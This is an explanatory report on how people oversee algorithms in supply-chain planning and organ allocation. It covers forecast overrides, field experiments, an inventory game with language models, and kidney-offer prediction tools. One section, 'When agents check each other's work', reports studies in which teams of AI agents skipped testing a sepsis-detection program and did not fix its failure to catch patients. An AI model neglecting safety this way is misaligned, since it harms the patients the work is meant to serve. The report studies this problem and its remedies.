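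The software was only part of the problem. In early 2024, according to two former employees, fewer than a third of truck deliveries to the company's distribution centres were complete and unloaded on time, so even a perfect order would often have arrived late or incomplete.

A forecast can also fail when the data are accurate, because demand has changed in a way the training data don't reflect. Alibaba aims to retrain its network every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. That helps with gradual change, but in the first weeks of an epidemic or after a competitor's product recall, the model's forecasts are still based on ordinary months. A planner who has read the news may have information that the model lacks.

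Shortages make the problem worse by hiding demand. If a shop sells out of its 60 sandwiches by noon, its records show 60 sales even if customers wanted 100. Software that treats sales as demand will order about 60 again, and the next day's sales will appear to confirm the forecast. A reviewer who compares forecasts only with recorded sales would miss the error. Xie and colleagues correct for it by estimating the missing demand from the time a product ran out.

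### How errors spread between firms

Orders that are each reasonable can add up to a bad result. Suppose the retailer sells 400 cartons a week, and its supplier buys from a manufacturer using the same reorder rule, delivery time and safety stock. Sales rise by 10 percent, to 440, and stay there. Each firm uses the latest week's demand as its forecast.

| | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Supplier orders |
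|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| First week after | 440 | 560 | 1,040 |
| Second week after | 440 | 440 | 80 |
| Third week after | 440 | 440 | 440 |

The retailer orders 440 cartons to replace those it sold, plus 120 to raise its stock target to three weeks of sales at the higher rate. The supplier sees orders jump from 400 to 560, assumes demand will stay at that level and raises its own stock target by 480. The manufacturer receives an order two and a half times the usual size, then almost nothing. Operations researchers call this the bullwhip effect. Real firms usually average their forecasts over several weeks, which makes the swings smaller.

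Reviewing orders one at a time does little to prevent this, because each order is correct given what the firm placing it knows. Sharing information helps more. If the supplier could see that customers were buying 440 cartons, its first order would be 680 instead of 1,040.

The swings could also grow if many firms relied on the same model. Suppose twenty equally large retailers buy from one manufacturer, and each has a typical forecast error of 10 percent. The typical error in total demand is only about 2 percent if their errors are independent, because they mostly cancel out, but it stays at 10 percent if all twenty make the same error. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, already sells companies forecasts that draw partly on Amazon's own model. It combines several models and applies them to each customer's products, so its customers' errors would not be identical. But no customer can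 tell how closely its errors match its competitors', so the forecast supplier or a regulator would have to check.

### Targets that leave people out

Supplier-scoring software can combine late deliveries, financial accounts and news reports into one number. Suppose it confuses a small parts maker with a sanctioned company with a similar name. The buyer sees "high risk" and chooses the next firm on the list. The parts maker loses the order without learning why, and the buyer never sees how it would have performed. If several buyers get their scores from the same provider, the parts maker could lose most of its customers because of one wrong record. A buyer can reduce this risk by looking at the facts behind a score before acting on it and letting the supplier dispute them.

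Cost targets can also leave out working conditions and safety. A purchasing system's data includes prices and delivery dates but usually not unpaid overtime or blocked fire exits. A program built to find the cheapest punctual supplier may therefore select a factory that saves money by endangering its workers. A routing program that minimises delivery time may produce schedules that drivers can meet only by skipping breaks. A planner who checks each recommendation against the same cost target will approve it. Someone has to collect the missing information and decide which suppliers or schedules to rule out, regardless of the savings.

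With medicines and food, even an ordinary forecasting error can hurt people. A company that runs out of a product loses roughly the profit on the missed sales, so it has little commercial reason to keep much safety stock of a cheap antibiotic with a thin margin, even though a patient who needs the drug would lose far more. The rate at which Alibaba trades shortages against storage time may be reasonable for shampoo, but it would be a poor basis for stocking insulin. The bullwhip effect adds to the danger, because hospitals that fear a shortage may order more than they need, and a supplier's software can treat the extra orders as higher use and send scarce stock to whoever ordered most. For essential products, pharmacists or public-health officials could set minimum stock levels that the software is not allowed to reduce to save money.

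### When agents check each other's work

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents running on the same model. This gives companies that divide a task among several agents reason to doubt that the agents will catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why teams behave less ethically.

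In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but with the data available, no program could do both. Agents worked either alone or in a team of one manager and eight programmers, who each wrote a part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from how capable its model is or from the team's results on another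 task.

Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to discover that it would miss patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the average gap on that task, but they explained the news results less well. Another AI model labelled the behaviours from transcripts and had to support its labels with quotations. It also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced the labels.

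Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product and able to change any part of it.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and only on software and consulting tasks, so the size of the effect in purchasing or planning is unknown. But some supply-chain systems divide work similarly. At the manufacturer described earlier, four agents worked in sequence before planners received an alert. If the sales data had contained duplicate records and each agent had checked only its own step, the planners would have received a well-supported recommendation to fix a shortage that did not exist.

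## When do planners improve on a supply-chain algorithm?

A planner who called the manufacturer's customers might learn that the extra orders were duplicates and cancel the transfer. Another planner might cancel a transfer that the region needed. Many companies record what the software recommended, what the planner chose and what customers then bought, and researchers have used such records since at least the 1980s to see whether planners' changes more often help or harm.

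### Small changes and large ones

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Three made medicines, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast from past sales, then staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production met to agree the final figure, using promotion plans, weather forecasts and news from customers. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports that the manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts. The retailer changed 8 percent in one product group and 14 percent in another.

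In three of the four companies, planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 cartons for a product whose sales usually vary by about 150 from month to month. A planner who knows that a supermarket is about to promote the product might raise the forecast to 1,600, which could be wrong by hundreds of cartons and still be closer than the software's forecast. A planner who changes it to 1,030 is unlikely to have evidence that precise. The 2006 paper cites experiments in which people saw patterns in random variation, and one in which they kept making adjustments even though a screen showed that these were costing them money.

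Planners did worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, and their increases were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. Some planners may also aim high on purpose, because they would rather have stock left over than run out. But the ordering software already adds safety stock for that reason, so the company pays for extra stock on top of it.

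Later evidence is less favourable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly related to future sales. Applying a statistical correction for the planners' usual bias after they had made their changes improved the forecasts. Such a correction can remove a consistent error, such as adding too much for every promotion, but can't make up for information the planner didn't have.

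### Overruling the software or correcting its forecast

Decisions about what to stock are harder to judge, because when a buyer keeps a product the software would have removed, nobody sees what the shop would have earned by using the shelf for something else. An American retailer of replacement car parts got around this problem by ignoring some of its buyers' overrides at random. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes the experiment, which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha designed.

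The retailer's software used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores. Buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. Over 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77 percent less profitable.

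The exception was new products, for which the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent. Dealerships replace parts on new cars while the warranty lasts, so an independent retailer has few sales from which to predict demand. But dealerships order those parts from manufacturers, and the retailer's buyers talked to the manufacturers regularly and could learn which parts were starting to sell. The software had no access to these conversations. Most parts were older, though, and the software had a long sales history for these, so the buyers' overrides lost more than they gained overall.

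In a later experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele let buyers at a spare-parts chain change the sales forecast that an algorithm used to decide what to stock (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025). Profitability was 4.92 percent higher than with no human intervention.

The *Web Appendix* by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele breaks down the gain from an experiment with 24 buyers and 17,476 products. The top fifth of products by the previous year's earnings produced about 97 percent of the net gain, although they had brought in only about 83 percent of the earnings. For some low-earning products, the buyers' changes reduced profit. The company could therefore have left most of its products to the software at little cost.

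The second arrangement plausibly worked better because a buyer who has heard that a part is starting to sell knows something about demand, but may not know how best to divide shelf space among thousands of parts. However, the two experiments differed in more than the buyers' role, so they do not prove that people should correct forecasts and never overrule decisions. The first experiment, for example, concerned products that the software had already marked for removal.

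Kesavan and colleagues also work out how much a buyer has to know for a change to be worthwhile. Let *ε* be the error in the software's forecast and *η* the buyer's change to it. The error afterwards is *ε* + *η*, and its variance, a measure of how widely it is spread, is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

The covariance term is negative if the buyer tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Leaving aside any average bias, the buyer's changes improve accuracy only if the covariance is below −½ var(*η*). Buyers with real knowledge can therefore make forecasts worse if their changes are too erratic. At the spare-parts chain, the changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their tendency to offset the software's errors removed 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770.

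A small change adds little variance, so even a weak correlation with the software's error is enough to make it worthwhile. Small changes often did harm at the four companies in the 2009 study, which suggests that the planners who made them had almost no useful information.

### Changing the plan in shops and warehouses

People who carry out a plan may depart from it because of costs the software ignores. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) examined 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets, where managers consistently changed the recommended orders. The paper suggests that managers may think the system is wrong, or may have incentives that differ from its goal of minimising cost. For example, a manager with too few staff to unpack Friday's delivery could sensibly order some of it for Wednesday.

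*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) takes a less favourable view of similar behaviour, linking it to behavioural biases. In its field experiment, store managers delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. Order records don't show whether a manager who ordered two days early was avoiding a pile of unopened boxes or worrying for no reason, so a company that wants to know has to ask.

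At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which box to use and in what order to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022) that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. According to slides by the researcher Christina Imdahl, about three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took about 50 percent longer.

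Sun and colleagues distinguish packers who knew of a better solution from packers who could not, or did not want to, follow a complicated one. A packer might see that a padded coat will not fold as small as the software assumes, or might give up on a box whose items fit only in a complicated arrangement. In both cases the packer loses time trying the small box first. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. Alibaba used its workers' overrides to improve the software's instructions, which helped even where the workers had no better solution.

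The evidence for human judgement is stronger in staff scheduling. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a statement by 42 researchers and practitioners, summarises studies of retail managers who often override computer-made work schedules, and these overrides are associated with higher labour productivity. Managers know about local conditions and what each employee can do, especially new employees, on whom the software has little data. They also know which rules they can relax, and many of their final schedules break the availability limits recorded in the system. An employee may have told the manager they could work those hours, or may have felt unable to refuse, and productivity figures can't show which happened.

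Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, which relays a 2026 Business Insider report on internal documents, describes an Amazon tool that rechecks staffing every few minutes and suggests moving workers between tasks. Managers have been bypassing it, and some believe warehouses change too quickly for an algorithm to account for every situation. Amazon thinks too much human judgement interferes with the algorithm. The documents project savings of $193 million a year, but that figure assumes managers follow the tool, so it is not evidence of whether they are right to bypass it.

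### An inventory game with a language model

The software in these field studies could not read a product description or explain its recommendation. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested whether people still add anything when a language model does both. They first compared the model with a standard algorithm, without people, on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated cases. In 720 cases, demand is artificial and may, for example, jump, drift or move in cycles. The other 600 use the 2019 weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing chain H&M. Deliveries are immediate in some cases, take four periods in others, and in others are unreliable, with a quarter of orders never arriving.

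The standard algorithm is a version of the reorder method that caps the size of each order. It gives all past sales equal weight and assumes that every order arrives when promised. The score is the profit earned divided by the profit from serving every customer without ever storing an unsold item, so a score of 1 is practically impossible. A loss scores 0.

The algorithm alone scored 0.445, Gemini 3 Flash (a small, fast Google model) alone scored 0.494, and the model with access to the algorithm's recommendation scored 0.538. The model helped most when deliveries were unreliable. In one case, the algorithm recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 tops as on their way. The model worked out that several shipments were lost, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210 more.

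But when demand varied randomly around a steady level, the algorithm did better alone. In one such case, the model mistook a single period of high demand for a lasting increase, much as people in the forecasting experiments saw patterns in noise. The model working alone also barely adjusted for the cost of running out. It had stock left over in 74 percent of periods when a lost sale cost as much as storing an item for one period, and in 76 percent when a lost sale cost 19 times as much.

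The researchers then had 69 people play an inventory game in a classroom, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person managed swimwear, a blazer and a pair of trousers, one at a time, with a different form of help for each product. The forms of help came in random order. Some people did not finish, which left 187 games. For comparison, the researchers ran the model alone 100 times on each product.

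| Who decides each order? | What help or guidance is there? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | None | 0.376 |
| Person | The algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model | The algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person | Both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model | The algorithm's recommendation, and optional written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

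People who made the final decision with the model's help did better than both the model alone and people who had only the algorithm, and both differences were statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments gave little reason to expect such a result.

People who only gave guidance were closer to being on the loop than in the loop, and they did not measurably improve the model's results. Their average score was slightly below the model's score without them, though the margins of error overlap. If they noticed a problem just after one pause, they had to wait until the next to give advice, then rely on the model to turn it into the right quantity. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

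The records show that people often departed from the model's advice just after a jump in demand. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than the model suggested, and more as autumn approached. A quarter of trouser orders never arrived. The model sometimes failed to detect this and followed the algorithm, which still counted the missing trousers as on their way. In the later periods, people ordered more trousers than the model advised. One participant who could only give guidance told the model to "hedge against orders that may not arrive".

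### How many people did the model help?

The average score can rise even if no player beats both the model's score and the score they would have had without its help. This can happen, for example, if weak players copy the model and strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many players beat both scores.

Nobody played the same game with and without the model, so the researchers had to compare groups. Suppose that 70 percent of people would score no more than 0.5 even if each could take the better of their own score and the model's. If only 30 percent of people working with the model score 0.5 or less, then at least 40 percent must have done better through working with it. The general formula is

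share of people who gain ≥ the largest value of *F*ₐ(*t*) − *F*ᵦ(*t*)

where *F*ₐ(*t*) is the share who would score *t* or less with the better of the two separate results, and *F*ᵦ(*t*) is the share who score *t* or less working together. The estimated minimum was 60 percent of people for the swimwear, 30 percent for the blazer and 36 percent for the trousers.

The paper's claim that at least 30 to 60 percent of individuals benefit comes from these figures. It is weaker than it sounds because the bound counts a tiny gain the same as a large one and doesn't count the people who did worse. The estimated average effect on individuals was slightly negative for the blazer and clearly positive only for the swimwear.

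The groups were also small, with about 21 people in each, because the 187 games were spread over three products and three arrangements. Two groups of that size can easily differ by 20 percentage points at some score by chance, and because the formula takes the largest gap, chance pushes the estimate up. The swimwear result is too large to attribute to chance, but the other two are not.

### Would the result hold in a company?

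The statistical tests show that the averages for these three products were unlikely to be due to chance, but not how people would do with the thousands of others a retailer sells. The participants also had no job or grade at stake and could give each product full attention. At 20 seconds a decision, a planner with 5,000 products would need almost 28 hours to review each once. Reviewing only the products that earn the most, as the spare-parts results suggest, would make the task manageable.

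People helped partly by correcting a fault that an engineer could have removed. The algorithm kept counting lost orders as on their way indefinitely. A rule that wrote off any order a set number of days overdue would have fixed much of this without a person or a language model. Most companies could also trace a missing order through an invoice, a tracking number or a call to the supplier. In another respect, the game was easier than real work, because players could see how many items customers had wanted even when stock ran out.

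The benchmark tested three small models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Baek and colleagues found that people improved on the model through the same kind of reasoning that the model used to improve on the algorithm. A model better at this reasoning would leave people fewer errors to correct, but it might also help them more by explaining itself better. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* accepts results from new models, which can show how well they order without help. Someone would have to repeat the game to find out whether people still improve on them.

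### What the reviewers knew

The car-parts buyers improved on software because they had private information from their suppliers. The classroom players had essentially the same information as the model, but improved on it because they sometimes interpreted that information better. Better software can take over the players' contribution, but even a perfect forecasting model can't use what buyers learn from suppliers in unrecorded conversations.

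Companies could try to record more of what their managers know. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, point out that much of the information an ordering system needs, especially in small businesses, exists only in managers' memories and informal talk. In their design, a language model questions the manager about things like delivery times and storage limits, and conventional software then calculates the order. Costs were 32.1 percent lower than when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did both steps. Giving GPT-4o the correct facts did not significantly improve its orders, so its main weakness was in the calculation.

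But another language model, trained on real conversations, simulated the managers in these tests. A real buyer might not think to mention a supplier's remark, or might keep it private. The spare-parts experiment is better evidence that the same division of work can succeed with real staff, since its buyers gave their view of demand and left the rest to an algorithm.

People may matter most in a crisis. Cohen and colleagues argue that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed the weakness of automated systems that lack human judgement, but the average results of the field experiments don't test this claim. A planner's performance on ordinary orders may not predict how useful they would be when a port closes.

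Staff must also be willing to use what they know. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting an AI's advice, even when those people were right.

A company can test whether its planners help by copying the car-parts retailer. It would ignore a small random share of overrides and compare the results for new and old products, large and small changes, and increases and decreases. The company loses some money whenever it ignores an override that was right. That loss is acceptable for spark plugs, but for insulin the company should test the overrides on past data instead.

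## How are donated organs ranked and offered, and where do clinicians decide?

In organ allocation, written rules determine the order in which patients receive an offer, and clinicians decide whether each patient should accept it. A transplant service can't test its clinicians the way the car-parts retailer tested its buyers, because ignoring a random share of refusals would mean transplanting kidneys that surgeons had judged wrong for their patients.

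### One donor in the United Kingdom

After consent for donation, specialist nurses record the donor's medical details. The national transplant registry sends the essential details to the ranking program, along with the records of every patient actively waiting for that type of organ. The program produces a **match run**, a ranked list of compatible patients for one donated organ. Each organ has its own run, so a patient who comes first for one kidney may come thirtieth for the next.

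Clinicians had more power before the ranking programs, when a donor's organs went to the nearest transplant centre, which chose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant describes that process as neither equitable nor transparent. To replace it, statisticians simulated many possible schemes with different weights for each factor. A working group of clinicians, scientists, managers and patients then compared the results.

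The software's public record from June 2025 describes checks besides the clinicians' final decision on each offer. Staff report each scheme's results to an advisory group every six months, and the five-year review also covers whether the scheme's principles still hold. Patients can challenge the information used and ask a person about their own place on a match run. NHS Blood and Transplant says it answers every challenge with reasons.

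These checks catch different mistakes. The risks listed in the record include data errors and software that fails to reflect the latest clinical requirements. If a wrong test result makes a patient appear incompatible with most donors, the patient drops off the match runs, so the centre receives no offers for them and its clinicians have nothing to review. Someone has to notice the error in the patient's data. The patient could challenge it, but according to the record, people may not know how the schemes use their information.

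### The American score and priority order

*Organ Allocation and Transplantation* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) describes how 55 regional non-profit organisations in the United States arrange the recovery of organs and offer them under national rules. Before any offer is made, clinicians can set filters that exclude certain organs. A surgeon might refuse all kidneys from donors above a certain age, for one patient or for the whole centre. The software removes patients from an organ's list if a filter excludes that organ or if they are incompatible with it.

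It then needs a measure of the kidney's quality, the **KDPI** (Kidney Donor Profile Index). Scores range from 0 to 100 percent, and kidneys with higher scores are expected to last for less time. The KDPI combines facts about the donor such as age, height, weight, cause of death, diabetes, high blood pressure and a blood test of kidney function. Until 2024 it also included the donor's race, one of several disputed elements in transplant formulas. A KDPI of 85 percent means that 85 percent of the kidneys recovered in the previous year had a lower risk score, not that the kidney has an 85 percent chance of failure.

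The software sorts patients into priority categories, then ranks them by points within each category. Patients whose main tissue markers all match the donor's come first. Patients whose antibodies rule out almost every donor also get very high priority, because they may wait years for another compatible kidney. Kidneys with a KDPI of 20 percent or less go preferentially to the 20 percent of patients expected to live longest after a transplant.

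Patients receive points on a common scale for waiting time, distance and other factors. Being 125 nautical miles closer to the organ is worth one year of waiting, and having donated an organ is worth four years. Suppose two patients in the same category differ only in distance and waiting time. One has waited four years and is 25 nautical miles from the kidney, and the other has waited four and a half years and is 150 nautical miles away. The nearer patient ranks higher by the equivalent of six months of waiting.

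Other countries use different rules. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, gives kidneys from donors over 65 to older patients, while the British scheme matches donors and patients by risk group.

Most ranking software in use therefore combines fixed rules with statistical scores. Statisticians derive scores like the KDPI from the results of past transplants, but the software doesn't learn a new formula from each case. Machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in data, mostly appears in tools that would predict what happens to an offer or advise the people handling it.

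### Offers and refusals

Offers usually begin before surgeons remove the organs, as they did for 93 percent of American deceased-donor kidneys in 2025. The regional organisation sends provisional offers for many patients at once, and each centre has an hour to reply. A provisional acceptance often depends on further information that the KDPI does not include, such as a biopsy or scan. The organisation then makes final offers to the interested patients in order.

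The number of offers depends heavily on the kidney's quality. Ashlagi and Roth give these medians for donors whose kidneys surgeons transplanted in 2024:

| KDPI | Median number of offers per donor |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 6 |
| 20–35% | 9 |
| 35–60% | 19 |
| 60–85% | 74 |
| 85–100% | 181 |

American centres refused about 38 million offers in 2022 and 2023, in about 881,000 separate decisions. A centre often refuses the same organ for many patients at once, and the average decision covered 43 patients. Clinicians probably did not consider each of those patients individually, though they may not have needed to if the problem was the kidney itself.

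A kidney deteriorates the longer it stays cold between removal and transplant, so the delay from each refusal makes it less attractive to the next centre. Centres can refuse a poor-quality kidney for thousands of patients before one accepts it or the organisation discards it.

### Predicting what surgeons will do

A program that could predict refusals might save some of this time. *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* compares several models trained on donor and patient characteristics. The simplest, a logistic regression, had an average precision of 0.0645, and a method that combines many decision trees did best. To calculate average precision, researchers rank all offers from most to least likely to be accepted. For each accepted offer, they find the share of offers ranked at or above it that were accepted, then average these shares. A perfect model scores 1, and random ranking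 scores about the share of all offers that centres accept. American transplant and refusal totals imply that centres accept fewer than one in 400 offers, or 0.0025. If the study's data were similar, even the simple model did far better than chance, though most of the offers it ranked highly would still be refused.

Ashlagi and Roth cite evidence that the risk of a kidney going unused rises substantially when just a few centres each turn it down for several patients, even if they do so before the kidney is recovered. In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) developed models that update estimates of this risk as offers proceed.

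All these models predict what surgeons will do, which may not be what is best for patients. If centres have been too cautious about kidneys from older donors, the models will learn to predict refusals. Surgeons who see these predictions may then become even more cautious.

### The Missouri trial

Researchers at the Missouri University of Science and Technology (Missouri S&T) have built tools for both the staff who offer donated organs and the transplant centres that decide whether to accept them. Missouri S&T's *WTC 2025* (2025), the project's news page, describes three deep learning models that predict whether a kidney will be used, whether a centre will provisionally accept it and whether the centre will finally accept it. The team also consulted 39 transplant professionals and patients. Staff who place organs wanted AI to screen for kidneys that would be hard to place, while transplant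 centres preferred to use it for a second opinion.

The "field trial" that the project page announced for 2026 uses simulated offers on a copy of the national offer screen, so no patient's treatment depends on it. *The Influence of AI Support on Surgeons' Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant Cases*, by Getahun, Babaee and colleagues, describes the design. Surgeons review past donor cases and see an AI score before deciding, after making an initial decision, or not at all. The researchers compare the surgeons' decision times across these three conditions, and how well their choices agree with real decisions and outcomes.

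On 15 July 2026, the American Society of Transplant Surgeons announced in *Participate in Study* that the trial was launching and asked people who evaluate kidney offers to register. The team does not appear to have published results yet. Based on preliminary work, Getahun and colleagues expect surgeons to decide best when the score comes second and fastest when it comes first, but the ChatGPT trial described earlier found no significant difference in doctors' scores between the two orders.

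Agreement with real decisions is an imperfect measure of success, because those decisions may have contributed to the problem. McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues (2023) note in *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance decisions* that surgeons and hospitals vary widely in which kidneys they accept. Outcomes are better evidence, but they exist only for transplanted kidneys.

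In Missouri S&T's *Whittling down the wait list* (2025), Richard Threlkeld, who works for Valiant AI, a partner in the trial, says that national adoption would "conservatively" save thousands of kidneys a year. Establishing that number would take a trial with live offers, rather than a simulation, to count how many more kidneys reached patients and measure how long those kidneys lasted.

### Language models as a selection committee

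A hospital has to put patients on the waiting list before they can appear on any match run. For livers, a committee of specialists makes this decision. An international team tested whether a panel of language models, each with a clinical role, could help. According to York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?*, the researchers used data on more than 8,000 American liver recipients. The panel predicted survival to six months with 95 percent accuracy and to one year with 92 percent accuracy, and it identified more than 98 percent of contraindications (medical reasons not to transplant).

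These accuracy figures are hard to interpret because York University does not report how many recipients survived. If 92 of every 100 survived the year, a program that predicted survival for everyone would also be 92 percent accurate. Committees had already approved the real patients, while the patients with contraindications were simulated and may have been easier to recognise than real borderline cases. The data therefore can't show how the panel would judge patients on whom committees disagree. The researchers present the panel as support for a committee and leave responsibility with the transplant team.

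### Would a language model choose the same patient?

A study of how chatbots choose kidney recipients compared them with research participants who had no specified medical training, according to *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), an announcement from Penn State University, where most of the researchers work. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reported in September that chatbots choose faster and with less nuance than human doctors, but the study did not compare them with doctors.

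Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. They presented the study, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, at a conference in June 2026. In the first test, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and the researchers put 14 such choices to each model 60 times. People went against the majority choice 17.31 percent of the time. The rates for the eight models in this comparison ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

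In a second test, with 289 human participants, people generally put more weight on age than on drinking, but many models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even one who drank heavily and had had cancer. In cases designed to divide opinion, most models often chose differently from the majority of people. They gave more weight to expected years of life and hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more to time spent waiting. When the researchers offered a coin flip as an option, people chose it fairly often, but the models rarely did.

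The researchers partly reduced the difference through training. They took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. The best model went from predicting 58 percent of the choices to predicting 77 percent, about as well as a simple decision tree. When a coin flip was added as a third option, the trained models learned to express indecision, but mostly in the wrong cases, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people were undecided.

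The comparison is imperfect because the 17 percent measures disagreement between people, while the models' figures measure how often one system changes its answer. One person asked the same question 60 times might be as consistent as the models. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one system repeatedly, so its pattern of answers is what matters. They also say that the cases leave out medical compatibility and logistics, and that their results do not measure how a model would perform in a clinic. All nine models are more than a year old.

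An allocation system should produce the same list every time for the same data, as the British ranking program does. People argued over that program's weights before it produced any list, and anyone can read the policy. By contrast, nobody chose a language model's preference for light drinkers over young people, and a hospital that used the model might never discover it. The study is therefore a good reason not to let a chatbot rank patients, but it is not evidence against models that make narrower predictions, such as how long a kidney will last.

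### Should AI only advise?

In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues set out the European Society for Organ Transplantation's April 2026 position that AI "should augment, not replace, human expertise". They note that relatively few tools have reached routine practice and that transplant decisions are often urgent and irreversible. They also cite British studies in which transplant recipients were open to AI but wanted clinicians to remain responsible for high-stakes decisions. A working group that included patients agreed the position's wording through discussion, without a formal vote. In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Bhat (2026) reports that speakers at a transplant AI meeting in Toronto also stressed clinician oversight, as well as problems with data quality, fairness and fitting tools into clinical work.

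Kourounis and colleagues also warn about loss of skill and about automation bias, especially among inexperienced clinicians and under time pressure. They recommend regular "AI-off" practice, in which clinicians make decisions without the software. But both dangers exist even when the software only advises. Automation bias is likely when a junior doctor has a score on the screen and an hour to answer an offer. Keeping the final decision with a clinician protects the patient only if the clinician can tell when the score is wrong.

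The opposing argument is that making every offer wait for a person's answer also harms patients, even though nobody can identify which ones. More than 500,000 Americans are on dialysis, and only 27,574 people received a kidney in 2025. Ashlagi and Roth note that most people who could benefit from a transplant will die without one. Refusing a kidney can be right for a particular patient, who may do better to wait for another. But a long series of such refusals can leave a usable kidney untransplanted when it might have helped someone further down the list.

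Health services can save time without letting software accept an organ on a patient's behalf. Since 2012, Britain has had a fast track for organs at risk of going to waste. It starts once an organ has spent a certain time in cold storage or five centres have declined it, and gives participating centres 45 minutes to respond. American surgeons have been able to set filters that combine several conditions since 2022. For example, a filter can exclude older donors with poor kidney function except for patients who are hard to match. Ashlagi and Roth think software could help write better filters, because centres still refuse many organs that pass the existing ones.

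Both methods move some human judgement to an earlier stage. If a filter is too strict, it removes a patient from match runs, and the patient's surgeon never sees the kidneys the patient missed. A centre could check for this by looking at how the kidneys it filtered out performed in other centres' patients. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) goes further and proposes a model that would route some kidneys automatically and leave the rest to people. American organisations already bypass the match run for some organs they fear losing, a contested practice that depends on their staff's judgement.

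### Centres respond to the formula

Any formula, whether a committee wrote it or a machine learned it, depends on information from people who want their own patients to get organs. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In 2018, American heart allocation moved from three urgency levels to six. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart, went into the second-highest level. Those with a longer-lasting implanted pump went into the fourth. The share of patients with balloon pumps while they waited then rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent.

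Some of those patients surely needed the pump, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show why each doctor chose it. But a new policy is unlikely to have changed patients' medical need for it so much. The device can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs, and longer use has been linked to bleeding, so some patients may have taken on a medical risk to move up the list. A model trained on data from before 2018 would have learned to treat a balloon pump as a sign of a very sick patient, but the new policy gave doctors a reason to use it on less sick patients too.

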